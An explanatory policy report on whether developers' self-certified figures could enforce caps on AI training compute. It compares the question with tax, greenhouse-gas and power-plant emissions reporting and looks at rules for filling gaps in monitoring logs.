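# How accurate self-certification is, and whether it can enforce limits on AI training compute

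## What self-certification is and what a compute limit would ask a company to certify

Self-certification is a regulated party's own formal statement that it has complied with a rule. The regulator initially accepts the statement without checking it, though it may later ask for records or send an inspector. Governments rely on such statements in pollution control, export licensing, product safety and company accounts. They now also do so for artificial intelligence, because some jurisdictions attach legal duties to the amount of computing used to train a model, and the developer reports that amount. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical means of verifying reported figures in any of them.

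Some researchers want to go further and limit training compute itself. If such a limit relied on developers' own statements, the company signing a statement would also be the one to benefit if it were false. Other industries have used self-certification for decades, and their experience is the best available guide to how it would work for AI.

### Three ways for a regulator to learn the facts

Carmakers in the United States self-certify each new car by attaching a permanent label certifying that it meets every applicable federal safety standard. *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, an explanatory note by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general form, in which a supplier gives written assurance that its product conforms to a standard, based on test results or just on confidence in its own quality control. The supplier chooses where to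 test. Regulators can tighten the arrangement by specifying who must sign and by demanding access to the records. A NIST presentation on software security calls such declarations by far the most common way of vouching for products worldwide. Standards bodies prefer the term "first-party attestation", and Electropedia's entry for it advises against "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies.

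In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the company's statement. Many countries require a similar check for older cars, with a garage rather than the owner examining the brakes and lights every year or two. The owner usually pays the garage, so even a third-party auditor can have a reason to please the customer.

Third-party reporting needs no inspection. Someone who deals with the regulated party sends information straight to the regulator, as an employer does when it reports wages to the tax authority. The worker can still write a lower figure on the tax return, but the authority already has the true one. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that taxpayers misreported about 1% of income where there was substantial third-party reporting and about 55% where there was little or none. Third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap, because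 a waitress on a payroll and a self-employed plumber differ in other ways too. Tax officials think part of the gap comes from deterrence, meaning that people report honestly because they know the authority has the figures.

A company that rents its AI chips from a cloud provider is in roughly the same position as the employee, because the provider's billing records show how many chips it used and for how long. A company with its own data centres is closer to the plumber. Ansari rates billing records as usable for monitoring today but notes that they do not cover computing on a developer's own premises.

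### What the company would be counting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In practice, one FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

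Nobody counts the operations one by one. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for AI developers, offers a formula that works from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and *U* the average share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, running at half their peak. That comes to about 10²³ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models much higher, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 200,000 of the same chips would have to run at half their peak for more than a year.

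A law can use a training compute figure as a reporting threshold or as a cap. A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator. The EU has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California has its own. *Beyond Training* (2026) tabulates the existing rules and finds that they all work by triggering obligations. A compute cap is an amount or share of compute that a developer may not exceed. Caps appear mostly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which give figures. The outright bans in those four start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the proposals combine a threshold with a cap, requiring a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and imposing a ban from 10²⁷.

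A cap can also be a percentage of a company's computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit research aimed at more capable models to a small share of their computing, and they estimate the effects of a 15% cap. Their illustrative company uses 64% of its computing for that research, so it would have to move more than three quarters of the research computing to other uses.

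Suppose a developer signs the statement "None of our training runs this year used more than 10²⁷ FLOP." For this to be true, the developer must have measured its compute accurately, counted it the way the regulator does, and included every run it made. An inspector cannot confirm that the list of runs is complete by studying the runs on it. If the limit instead caps the share of compute used for a given purpose, the company must also state its total compute and sort each job by purpose. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they have no crisp definition of research that makes models more capable, and that there are many borderline cases.

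### How a certificate can be wrong

The most innocent reason for a wrong report is measurement error. In the formula above, average utilisation is often an estimate, and a developer may have to report before training ends. The European Commission therefore accepts figures that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. That allowance is sensible for a reporting threshold, but under a cap it could hide a violation. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a limit of 10²⁶ might have used 1.17 × 10²⁶, which would break the limit even though the report was within tolerance.

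A second kind of wrong figure arises when the rule is ambiguous and two honest people count the same run differently. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, leaving out the repeated calculations. The Commission has settled this for the EU by excluding them from the count. Other cases are harder to decide. If a developer generates 100 pieces of artificial training text and keeps the best ten, the computing behind all 100 counts. If it discards the results of a failed experiment in generating such text, that computing does not count. A developer that throws away a whole batch could reasonably argue for either including or excluding the computing behind it.

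A certificate can contain only correct figures and still omit something, such as a training run by a subsidiary, a model the company never released, or an entire data centre. The omission may be accidental or deliberate. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

Finally, a company could lie. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference (running finished models for users) and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one large model. The developer could also describe successive stages of a single run as several unrelated runs, each under the limit.

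Only some of this is false certification, which means an untrue statement of compliance that its maker knew, or should have known, was untrue. An honest estimate that turns out 20% low would normally not count. An omission may or may not count, depending on what the signatory knew and how hard they looked. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an error was deliberate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, told GAO that it lacks the data to separate wilful misreporting from mistakes. Audits for 2014 and 2015 found that, among Americans with income from a business of their own, about 65% had reported too little and 7.5% too much. This imbalance may reflect some intent, since arithmetic slips should go in both directions about equally. It does not show how much of the shortfall was intentional, because people also forget income more readily than they invent it.

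### Counting lies that nobody caught

The accuracy of self-certification is hard to measure because enforcement statistics cover only detected false statements. If the number of cases doubles, companies may be lying more or inspectors may be looking harder, and we can't tell which from the statistics alone.

IRS estimates suggest that audits miss a large share of underreported tax. The agency audits a random sample of returns. Because some examiners find more than others, it compares their results and calculates what the best examiner would have found on every return. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If the method is right, trained auditors missed nearly half of the lost tax. GAO was uneasy about how little the agency had done to explain the result. The estimate could be too low, because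 the adjustment can't account for tricks that every examiner misses, or too high, because some examiners may see violations that aren't there. In a small pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as ordinary examiners and generally identified different problems.

Researchers have found several ways to check companies' reports without relying on enforcement records. The most direct is to measure the activity independently, for example with a sensor downwind of a factory, and compare the reading with the company's report. This works only where the activity leaves a trace that an outsider can detect, and the instrument has errors of its own. Another way is a random audit. Because the companies are chosen by chance, they cannot prepare and the results apply to the whole population, but, as the tax figures show, auditors still find only what they are able to see. A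 third is a back-check, a second, independent measurement made soon after the first to test whether the auditor told the truth.

Two other methods rely on events that researchers do not arrange. The first uses corrections. Companies sometimes correct old figures under pressure from new management or a court, which shows which past statements were wrong. But corrections come late, and they leave out false statements that nobody had reason to re-examine. The second method, the natural experiment, uses a change that affects some companies and not others, such as a new penalty or monitoring rule. If the affected companies' reports shift at once while their operations stay the same, the earlier reports were probably inaccurate. This comparison can show that misreporting was common without identifying which companies misreported.

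### When a lie pays

Whether a company is tempted to lie depends on what it stands to gain and what it risks. In the simplest account, a false certificate pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from lying compared with telling the truth, *p* is the chance of detection, and *F* is the cost of being caught, including lost business and prosecution as well as any fine. The product *p* × *F* is the expected penalty. A regulator can raise either part of it. If the penalty is ten times the gain, catching slightly more than one lie in ten is enough to make lying a losing bet.

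The condition assumes that a company lies whenever it expects to gain from lying. This oversimplifies how nearly all companies decide and is unfair to many, since plenty of people tell the truth even when a lie would benefit them. The executive who signs a certificate also faces personal risks and rewards that may differ from the company's, and responds to the perceived chance of detection, which may be far from the real one. The chance of detection, *p*, depends on the kind of falsehood. An auditor can check a false figure for a declared run against chip logs and power bills, but has no figure to start from if the run is undeclared.

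Thresholds and caps differ most in *G*. A developer that admits to crossing the EU threshold must assess and reduce the risks of its model and report serious incidents. This takes staff and money, but the developer keeps the model and can sell it. By lying, it would avoid those duties and perhaps some scrutiny. A developer that admits to crossing a cap admits a violation, and one that respects the cap gives up whatever it would have gained from the extra compute. That may be a great deal, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a fairly smooth relationship in which more training compute means fewer errors by the model. A developer also gains more from cheating when its competitors obey, because it then pulls ahead of all of them. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) judge their own basic method of disclosure too weak to verify a slowdown,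 because a slowdown would create "significant adversarial pressure". For the same reason, a developer's clean record under a reporting threshold is weak evidence of how it would behave under a cap.

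## Companies' emissions reports compared with independent measurements

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions rarely measure them directly. An oil producer typically counts its wells, engines and fuel, then multiplies each by an emission factor, a standard estimate of how much gas such a source releases. AI companies calculate training compute in much the same way, multiplying things they can count by things they have to estimate. But outsiders can measure emissions in the air, so researchers have been able to check many company reports.

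### Satellite estimates for 279 companies

*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025), a King's College London study, compared the direct emissions that 279 companies around the world reported for 2022 with estimates from Climate TRACE. Climate TRACE is a non-profit project that uses data from more than 300 satellites and thousands of sensors on land, at sea and in the air. Seventy-five of the companies (27%) had under-reported by at least 20%. For the median company in this group, Climate TRACE's estimate was about three and a half times the reported figure. US energy companies, all of them oil and gas producers, made up 44% of the under-reporters but only 14% of the full sample.

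Climate TRACE lists facilities, not companies, so the researchers calculated each company's total by multiplying each facility's estimated emissions by the company's share in it and adding up the results. For example, they assigned a Canadian gas producer with a 43% share in one Alberta site 43% of that site's emissions. They then looked up the company's own figure in a commercial database of corporate reports. The two databases had no common identifier, so the researchers used software to match companies by name and kept only perfect matches. This left 279 of the 5,970 companies that had reported emissions. Assistants checked the commercial database against the published reports of all 75 under-reporters and found three small discrepancies, none large enough to change the result.

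Only 29 companies came within 20% of Climate TRACE's estimate. The other 175 reported more emissions than Climate TRACE could account for. Lepere and colleagues expected this, because Climate TRACE names the owners of facilities in only 14 of its roughly 80 subsectors and so misses many of a large company's sites. These gaps could also hide under-reporting. If a company left one plant out of its report but Climate TRACE missed two of its others, the company would seem to have reported accurately or even over-reported. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of companies under-report, or to determine whether under-reporting is more common than over-reporting.

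Climate TRACE's "observed" emissions for oil and gas facilities are largely estimates from engineering models of production, flaring and leaks, and it publishes no margins of error for them. If the models overestimate emissions from American shale wells, that one error would wrongly put many US producers in the under-reporting group. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because other studies also find that oil and gas companies report too little. That agreement is stronger evidence that companies under-report than of how much they under-report.

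Lepere and colleagues calculated that global emissions could be 9.48 billion tonnes higher than thought if the whole energy sector under-reported on the same scale as 47 energy companies in their sample. That figure should be treated with caution, because they selected those 47 for having under-reported, and another 32 energy companies in the sample had not.

The study could not establish whether anyone lied. US law does not require companies to publish a company-wide total, although large facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of the 33 US energy companies that under-reported, 12 tied part of their executives' pay to numerical emissions targets. This gave those executives a motive to under-report, but a weak one, because the targets affected only about 3% of their target pay on average. Poor estimates of leaks would explain why under-reporting was concentrated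 in oil and gas at least as well as dishonesty would.

### Companies that corrected themselves

Companies' own corrections to their emissions reports provide a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on satellites or models. In a November 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, researchers from Harvard and the University of Michigan analysed voluntary reports by 724 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies whose membership changes over time. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) reports that companies later revised 58% of the estimates they had published between 2010 and 2024, usually upwards. The study's preprint, *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, put the share at 59% and found that the understated emissions added up to more than twice the overstated ones. The rate of revision had held steady for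 a decade, so companies did not seem to be getting better at estimating their emissions.

A revision doesn't prove that the first figure was dishonest. Lauren Cohen, one of the researchers, acknowledged in a USA TODAY column, *Companies are lying about the damage they do to the environment*, that frequent revisions may show a commitment to accuracy. Cohen also reported that companies were more likely to revise their figures once they had tied executive pay to sustainability, though this was only a correlation. In an earlier version of the research, Cohen and Rouen (2025) took the imbalance between understatement and overstatement as a sign that "at least some of the misstatements are not errors".

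The imbalance alone is weak evidence that companies lied, because a flawed method can lead every honest user to err in the same direction. For example, companies undercounted their suppliers' emissions by billions of tons because many of them used a popular statistical model that treats every supplier as if it were in the United States (Stanford University, 2026).

Companies also revise their reported emissions more often when they expect someone to check. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, asked for public comment on climate disclosure and set up a climate enforcement team. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) counts how often companies changed their previously reported direct emissions by at least 5%. Public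 companies did so in 2.6% of cases a year before the SEC's announcement and 12.2% afterwards. Their likelihood of restating rose by 6.1 percentage points more than that of private companies, which the SEC does not oversee.

The SEC had not yet imposed a new reporting rule, so the errors must already have been in the reports, and many companies found them only when they had a reason to look. Both upward and downward corrections became more common, which suggests that neglect contributed to the errors, alongside any wish to understate emissions. The median upward correction was about 22%, compared with 12% for downward ones. From 2011 to 2023, changes of this size occurred in only 5.2% of company-years, so the much higher revision rate in the Harvard and Michigan study should not be read as a rate of large errors.

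### Whether outside assurance helped

Many companies pay an outside firm to check their emissions figures, which is called assurance. The Harvard and Michigan researchers found that assurance did not explain which figures companies later revised. Aobdia and colleagues' results were more favourable to assurance. After the SEC's announcement, companies that already had assurance made fewer upward corrections than those without it, and about as many downward ones.

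These findings may be compatible, because they concern different situations. A good outside checker might prevent some errors and expose others, and exposing errors would increase the number of revisions. Counting all revisions could therefore make assurance look useless even if it made the figures more accurate. Counting corrections made under the threat of regulation comes closer to measuring how many errors had gone uncorrected until then.

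Other evidence on audits is discouraging. Of the 75 under-reporters that Lepere and colleagues identified, 35 had said their sustainability reporting was audited. Under-reporters were less likely than the full sample to have such audits, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for company size, industry and location. None of this research randomly selected which companies got an auditor, unlike an experiment in Gujarat. Some companies may buy assurance because they value accuracy, and others because they need to look credible.

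### Careless sums and convenient ones

Some reporting errors are too clumsy to be deliberate. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (Garcia-Vega, Hoepner and colleagues, 2023) examined voluntary reports by 33 oil and gas companies from 2010 to 2019. The companies gave a total for their direct emissions and often broke it down by region, type of gas or line of business. In an average year, 38.9% of the companies had at least one breakdown that did not add up to the total. Royal Dutch Shell's breakdowns did not add up in 27 of 29 cases.

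Only about 40% of the companies with mismatches had made errors in their own favour. This should be weighed against the studies of revisions, because it shows that many mistakes in emissions accounts don't improve the company's image. A company that set out to deceive would presumably have made its sums add up, and this test can't detect a false report whose figures are consistent.

The best evidence of deliberate under-reporting comes from companies' emissions reports after a climate controversy. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 896 public companies and 480 such controversies between 2012 and 2021. They compared each company's reported emissions with an estimate based on its production and technology. In the four years after a controversy, companies reported lower emissions than estimated. There was little sign of this before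 the controversy, and other kinds of scandal had no such effect.

A company might emit less than the model predicts because it has cleaned up its operations, so Gipper and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as selling polluting plants or investing in cleaner technology. The low figures came mainly from companies that had done neither. They were also more common where managers had more discretion, such as in companies that had complicated networks of subsidiaries or that estimated their emissions instead of measuring them directly. Companies bought more assurance after a controversy, but the assurance reduced under-reporting only when the board also oversaw climate matters.

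The researchers found a second pattern that is hard to explain as carelessness. The same companies were more likely to recalculate their past emissions in years when they bought businesses and less likely in years when they sold them. The usual accounting rules call for recalculation in both cases, so that readers can compare like with like. Recalculating after a purchase raises the past figures and keeps emissions from appearing to jump, while recalculating after a sale lowers them and removes an apparent cut. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, but together they make the trend look better than it was.

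Even so, the comparison with expected emissions relies on a model, and reporting was largely voluntary. The study provides good evidence that some companies misreport their emissions under pressure, but it doesn't show how many do so in ordinary years.

### Beijing and Hubei's carbon markets

China's pilot carbon markets had stricter rules. From 2013, local governments required large emitters to report their emissions and hold enough permits to cover them. An outside verifier then visited each company, usually for a day, and checked its figures against its meters, fuel invoices and energy bills. Researchers later compared the reported and verified figures for 403 organisations in Beijing and 63 in Hubei province.

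In Beijing, the average gap between self-reported and verified emissions fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. Hubei's went from 6% in 2014 to 5% in 2015, a change small enough to be due to chance. At least half of the self-reported figures matched the verified ones, but a few were off by a factor of up to 1,000, mainly because someone had mixed up the units. Coal, gas and electricity all caused large errors at first, even though gas and electricity are metered.

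Inexperience seems to explain most of these errors. Researchers read 1,612 verification reports from Beijing and found that the average number of mistakes per organisation fell from 3.7 to 1.9 over the period. Most of the drop was in mistakes caused by inattention or misunderstanding the rules. The companies' incentives also reversed, which made it possible to test for cheating. Reporting high emissions for 2012 would have earned a company more free permits, whereas reporting low emissions in later years meant it needed fewer. Errors in the companies' favour shrank along with the rest.

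For the 2015 reports, Beijing stopped paying the verifiers and made the companies pay them instead. The researchers found no sign that companies switched to more lenient verifiers or that accuracy suffered. But the city still hired experts to grade every verification report and paid for a second verifier to revisit about a third of the organisations. These checks found no manipulation either. The researchers had only one year of data under the new arrangement. In Hubei, many companies had never filed a report of their own, so the 63 in the comparison may have been the more diligent ones.

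A larger problem is that the verifiers relied heavily on company paperwork. If a company forged a coal test and the verifier accepted it, both their emissions figures would be wrong and the gap between them would be zero. Something like this happened in the national carbon market that followed the pilots. S&P Global reported that in March 2022 China's environment ministry accused four consultancies of false reporting or negligence. The ministry said one of them had forged coal quality reports and advised power companies to submit fake samples. A narrowing gap can therefore mean that companies are reporting more accurately or that verifiers are accepting more false data.

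### Toxic chemicals and methane

Mandatory reporting in the United States has a longer history and a mixed record. The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register in which factories report the chemicals they release. The EPA queries suspicious entries and can take enforcement action, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air pollution monitors. Factories had reported large falls in their emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

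Air monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch does not identify the factory at fault. De Marchi and Hamilton added a statistical test based on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the numbers should therefore begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented figures often depart from this pattern. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit it, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that factories were not estimating them accurately. Rough guesses and rounding can also disturb the pattern, so the test could not prove that factories had lied.

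Later work is more favorable to the inventory. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used a change in regulation to test the lead figures again and found that they had become more accurate. A broader test of the inventory's figures for chemical releases and disposal found that they followed Benford's law, which is evidence against widespread manipulation. But this does not rule out consistent understatement, because the first digits would still follow the law if every factory halved its true figure.

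Reported methane emissions from oil and gas can be far too low even when reporting is compulsory. US facilities that emit greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year must report to the EPA using methods it has approved. Lepere and colleagues cite aerial surveys of six US oil and gas regions, published by Sherwin and others in 2024, that found roughly three times as much methane as official figures showed. They also cite research in Canada and Australia that put emissions at about twice the reported level.

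The main problem here seems to be the method of estimating emissions. The Australian research attributed the gap to emission factors based on production, which may not reflect conditions at actual sites. An average can easily miss a stuck valve or a faulty flare that releases a lot of gas in a short time. A company could apply an approved formula correctly, sign the report in good faith and still report far less than it emitted. That would not be false certification, but it would mislead a regulator just as much. US producers also report onshore emissions by large area instead of by site, so a survey crew that finds a leak cannot easily match it to an entry in a company's report.

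### Why the errors lean towards understatement

The size of these errors seems to depend heavily on how easy the quantity is to count. Beijing's organisations, working largely from bills and meters, came within about 4% of the verified figures after two years of practice. Methane estimates were out by a factor of two or three because the gas leaks from many places that nobody measures. Some regulators avoid this problem by requiring continuous monitors inside smokestacks. Counting the chips in a training run and the hours they ran is more like reading an electricity meter than estimating methane leaks. An honest developer with good records should therefore be able to give fairly accurate figures for the runs it declares, though perhaps not at the first attempt.

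Other kinds of self-reporting may also tend toward understatement, even when nobody intends a false report. Companies, like taxpayers, are more likely to forget an item than to invent one. They also have more reason to check a figure that looks embarrassingly high than one that looks low, so they are more likely to catch overstatements before publication. Deliberate understatement, of the kind that Gipper and colleagues found after scandals, adds to this bias.

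Companies' emissions reports tend to err towards whichever figure suits the company. Companies were more willing to report higher past emissions when doing so made the trend look better. Under a compute cap, a lower figure would suit the developer, so a regulator with no other information would do better to treat a developer's total as a minimum than as a best estimate. If developers' errors were random, the European Commission's 30% margin would do little harm to an industry-wide total, because overstatements and understatements would largely offset each other. The emissions record suggests that most errors would be understatements, which would not cancel out however many developers' reports were added together.

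## Smokestack meters and the Volkswagen emissions test

An oil company's estimate of its methane leaks can be badly wrong even when everyone involved is honest. US power stations report sulphur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain, much more accurately because the largest sources measure it continuously in the chimney. Meters don't guarantee accurate reports, though. Similar meters at coal plants in China produced less convincing results, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting far above the limit on the road.

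### How the Acid Rain Program works

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. It began in 1995 with the largest coal-fired generating units and expanded in 2000 to smaller coal units and to oil and gas units. By 2023 its sulphur dioxide rules covered 3,236 units, according to EPA's *Program Basics*. The government caps the industry's total emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one ton. Companies can trade allowances or save them for later. Each plant must end the year with enough allowances to cover what it emitted, but has no limit of its own.

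*Reducing power sector emissions under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (LaCount, Haeuber and colleagues, 2020) describes how the EPA learns what each plant emitted. The largest emitters must have a continuous monitor in each stack. The plant installs and maintains the monitor, calibrates it daily with reference gases and tests it every quarter across its full range. The plant must also compare the monitor with a separate stack test that follows an EPA method. It does this twice a year, or only once if the monitor's results are accurate enough, which saves the plant money.

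Every quarter the plant sends the EPA its data for each hour it ran. The EPA checks the files extensively, occasionally audits the monitoring equipment on site, and publishes the data. After the year ends, it compares each plant's emissions with its allowances and cancels the allowances used.

A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes a fixed sum for every excess ton. The law set this at $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) puts it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The plant must pay without waiting for a demand, and nobody has to prove that it meant to exceed its allowances. The statute, as published by govinfo, also requires the EPA to deduct the excess tons from the plant's future allowances, so the plant still has to make up for the excess after paying the penalty.

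Smaller sources face lighter requirements. Most units that burn gas or oil can calculate their sulphur dioxide from the quantity and quality of their fuel. In 2023 only 16.4% of the units in a related trading programme had continuous sulphur dioxide monitors, but those monitors measured 99% of the emissions, according to EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring*. A compute regulator could similarly meter the few largest data centres and accept estimates from the rest.

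### Full compliance, and what it cost

The programme's compliance record is close to perfect. Power Magazine reported that all 3,572 units covered in 2008 held enough allowances. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023) reports the same for every facility in 2021, and its *Program Compliance and Market Activity* does so for 2022. LaCount and colleagues, who all worked at the EPA, found near-complete compliance throughout the programme's history, with very little need for enforcement.

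Complying had become very cheap by 2021, when allowances averaged less than $1 a ton and companies held more than 71 million unused ones, enough to cover about 75 years of emissions at that year's rate. A plant that hid 10,000 tons would have saved less than $10,000. The 2008 result is more impressive, because allowances then averaged $179 and hiding the same amount would have saved about $1.8 million. Even then, an allowance cost far less than the penalty for lacking one, which EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* put at $3,152 a ton for 2006. A developer that had to abandon a training run to stay under a compute cap might lose much more, and it would have no allowances to buy instead.

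These compliance rates also depend on the reported emissions being accurate, so a plant whose monitor read 20% low could pass every year. The evidence on the reports' accuracy is fairly good. According to EPA's *Monitoring Insights*, the monitors' errors in the stack tests from 2017 to 2021 were smaller than the rules allowed, and had stayed constant or shrunk. But the plants are responsible for carrying out those tests.

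Instruments outside the plants provide a more independent check. Reported sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 94% between 1990 and 2019, and LaCount and colleagues note that average concentrations in the air fell by 91% between 1990 and 2018. Because the two declines are so similar, the plants are unlikely to have invented most of the reduction. The comparison is too coarse to reveal a plant that understates its emissions by a tenth, partly because power plants aren't the only source of the gas.

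### Why switching off the meter doesn't pay

Any metering system needs a rule for missing readings. The Acid Rain Program requires the plant to fill each gap with an estimate, which becomes less favourable to the plant as gaps grow longer or more frequent. If the regulator counted missing readings as zero, plants would have an incentive to let their monitors break down.

The table gives the standard procedure for replacing missing sulphur dioxide concentrations, from *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Availability is the share of the unit's operating hours, normally its last 8,760, with valid readings.

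| Availability | Length of gap | Value entered for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | The level that only a tenth of the last 720 valid hours exceeded, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | The level that only a twentieth of the last 720 valid hours exceeded, or the before-and-after average if higher |
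| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The unit's maximum potential concentration |

The rule is lenient towards an occasional fault, since a monitor that fails for an afternoon probably missed nothing unusual, but it is much stricter when a plant leaves its monitor off. The plant has to recalculate availability for every missing hour, so its availability keeps falling while the gap lasts. If a unit runs around the clock and has a perfect record when its monitor stops, its availability would drop below 95% after about 18 days, below 90% after 37 and below 80% after 73. Below 80%, the plant would have to report the highest concentration it could possibly emit, however cleanly it was running, and use up allowances accordingly.

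Plants seem to have responded as intended. EPA (2021) analysed about 181 million hourly records from 3,963 units between 2015 and 2019 and found that only 0.6% contained substituted data. About two fifths of the substituted records came from the formulas most likely to overestimate emissions. This doesn't prove that the rule kept substitution low, because daily and quarterly tests also help keep monitors working.

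### The same rule for a log of chip use

A regulator could apply the same principle to a log of how heavily a developer used its AI chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, performs about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day if it normally achieves 40% of its peak. If the log failed for an hour, the developer would enter the average of the neighbouring hours. If it failed for a week, the developer would enter a level that the cluster exceeded only a tenth of the time. A developer whose log was missing for more than a fifth of the year would have to assume that every chip had run at its peak. Each further missing day would then count as 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times the ordinary amount. An accurate log could not show a higher figure, so the developer would gain nothing by hiding a busy day.

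The rule would need some changes for computing. A developer can stop and start a job at will, so it could leave its chips idle for an hour, switch off the log, train at full speed and go idle again before switching the log back on. Averaging the hours on either side of the gap would then give a figure near zero. Using the high estimate from the start of any gap longer than a few minutes would be safer.

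When a chip log has a gap, the regulator also can't tell what the chips were doing. Sulphur dioxide counts against a plant's allowances whatever the electricity is used for, but a cap on training compute would not count work done for users. The regulator would therefore have to treat all unlogged computing as training and, if the cap applied to single runs, add it to the developer's largest run. If the cap were a percentage of the company's computing, such as the 15% in Larsen and Dean's proposal, the regulator would have to count the missing hours as restricted research. Otherwise, a high estimate of the missing computing would only raise the company's total and allow it to do more research.

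Filling gaps in a compute log with high estimates deters developers from leaving gaps only if a higher total would hurt them. A developer already well above the EU's reporting threshold would lose little by overstating its compute, whereas one close to a cap could lose the right to continue a training run. The rule also doesn't help where no log exists. Regulators can see a power station and count its chimneys, but for a data centre they would need a compute inventory, which is a full count of the chips a developer owns or rents.

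### China's monitored coal plants

From the end of 2013, China required more than 14,000 industrial firms to upload automatic hourly pollution readings to public websites. Existing coal plants then had to meet tighter sulphur dioxide limits by July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of stack gas in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions", such as the area around Beijing.

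Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected readings from 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016. They compared these with sulphur dioxide readings from a NASA satellite. The satellite can't distinguish neighbouring chimneys, so the researchers averaged its readings over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant. They limited the comparison to 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the coal power capacity in its circle.

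Outside the key regions, these plants' monitors showed a 32.5% fall in sulphur dioxide after the deadline, and the satellite showed a 20.8% fall. The satellite also picks up other sources, which would tend to dilute any change at the plant. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two figures were almost identical, at about 27%. In the key regions, the monitors showed a fall of 51% and the satellite showed no change. (The researchers measured changes on a logarithmic scale, on which 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

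The key-region result comes from only 190 monthly observations, which implies fewer than ten plants. The satellite estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest real improvement, but probably not one as large as the plants reported. Karplus and colleagues considered whether nearby factories had become dirtier and cancelled out the plants' progress, but the monitors at those factories showed no significant change.

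Missing data gave another reason for suspicion. Plants sometimes reported that their pollution controls were not working properly and had gaps in their readings, averaging 19 days. After the new limit took effect, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after a gap than before it, while readings elsewhere changed little. The plants may have repaired their equipment during the gaps, but a few weeks without readings would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to adjust a monitor. The penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant in breach stood to gain by faking its readings even if it expected to be caught.

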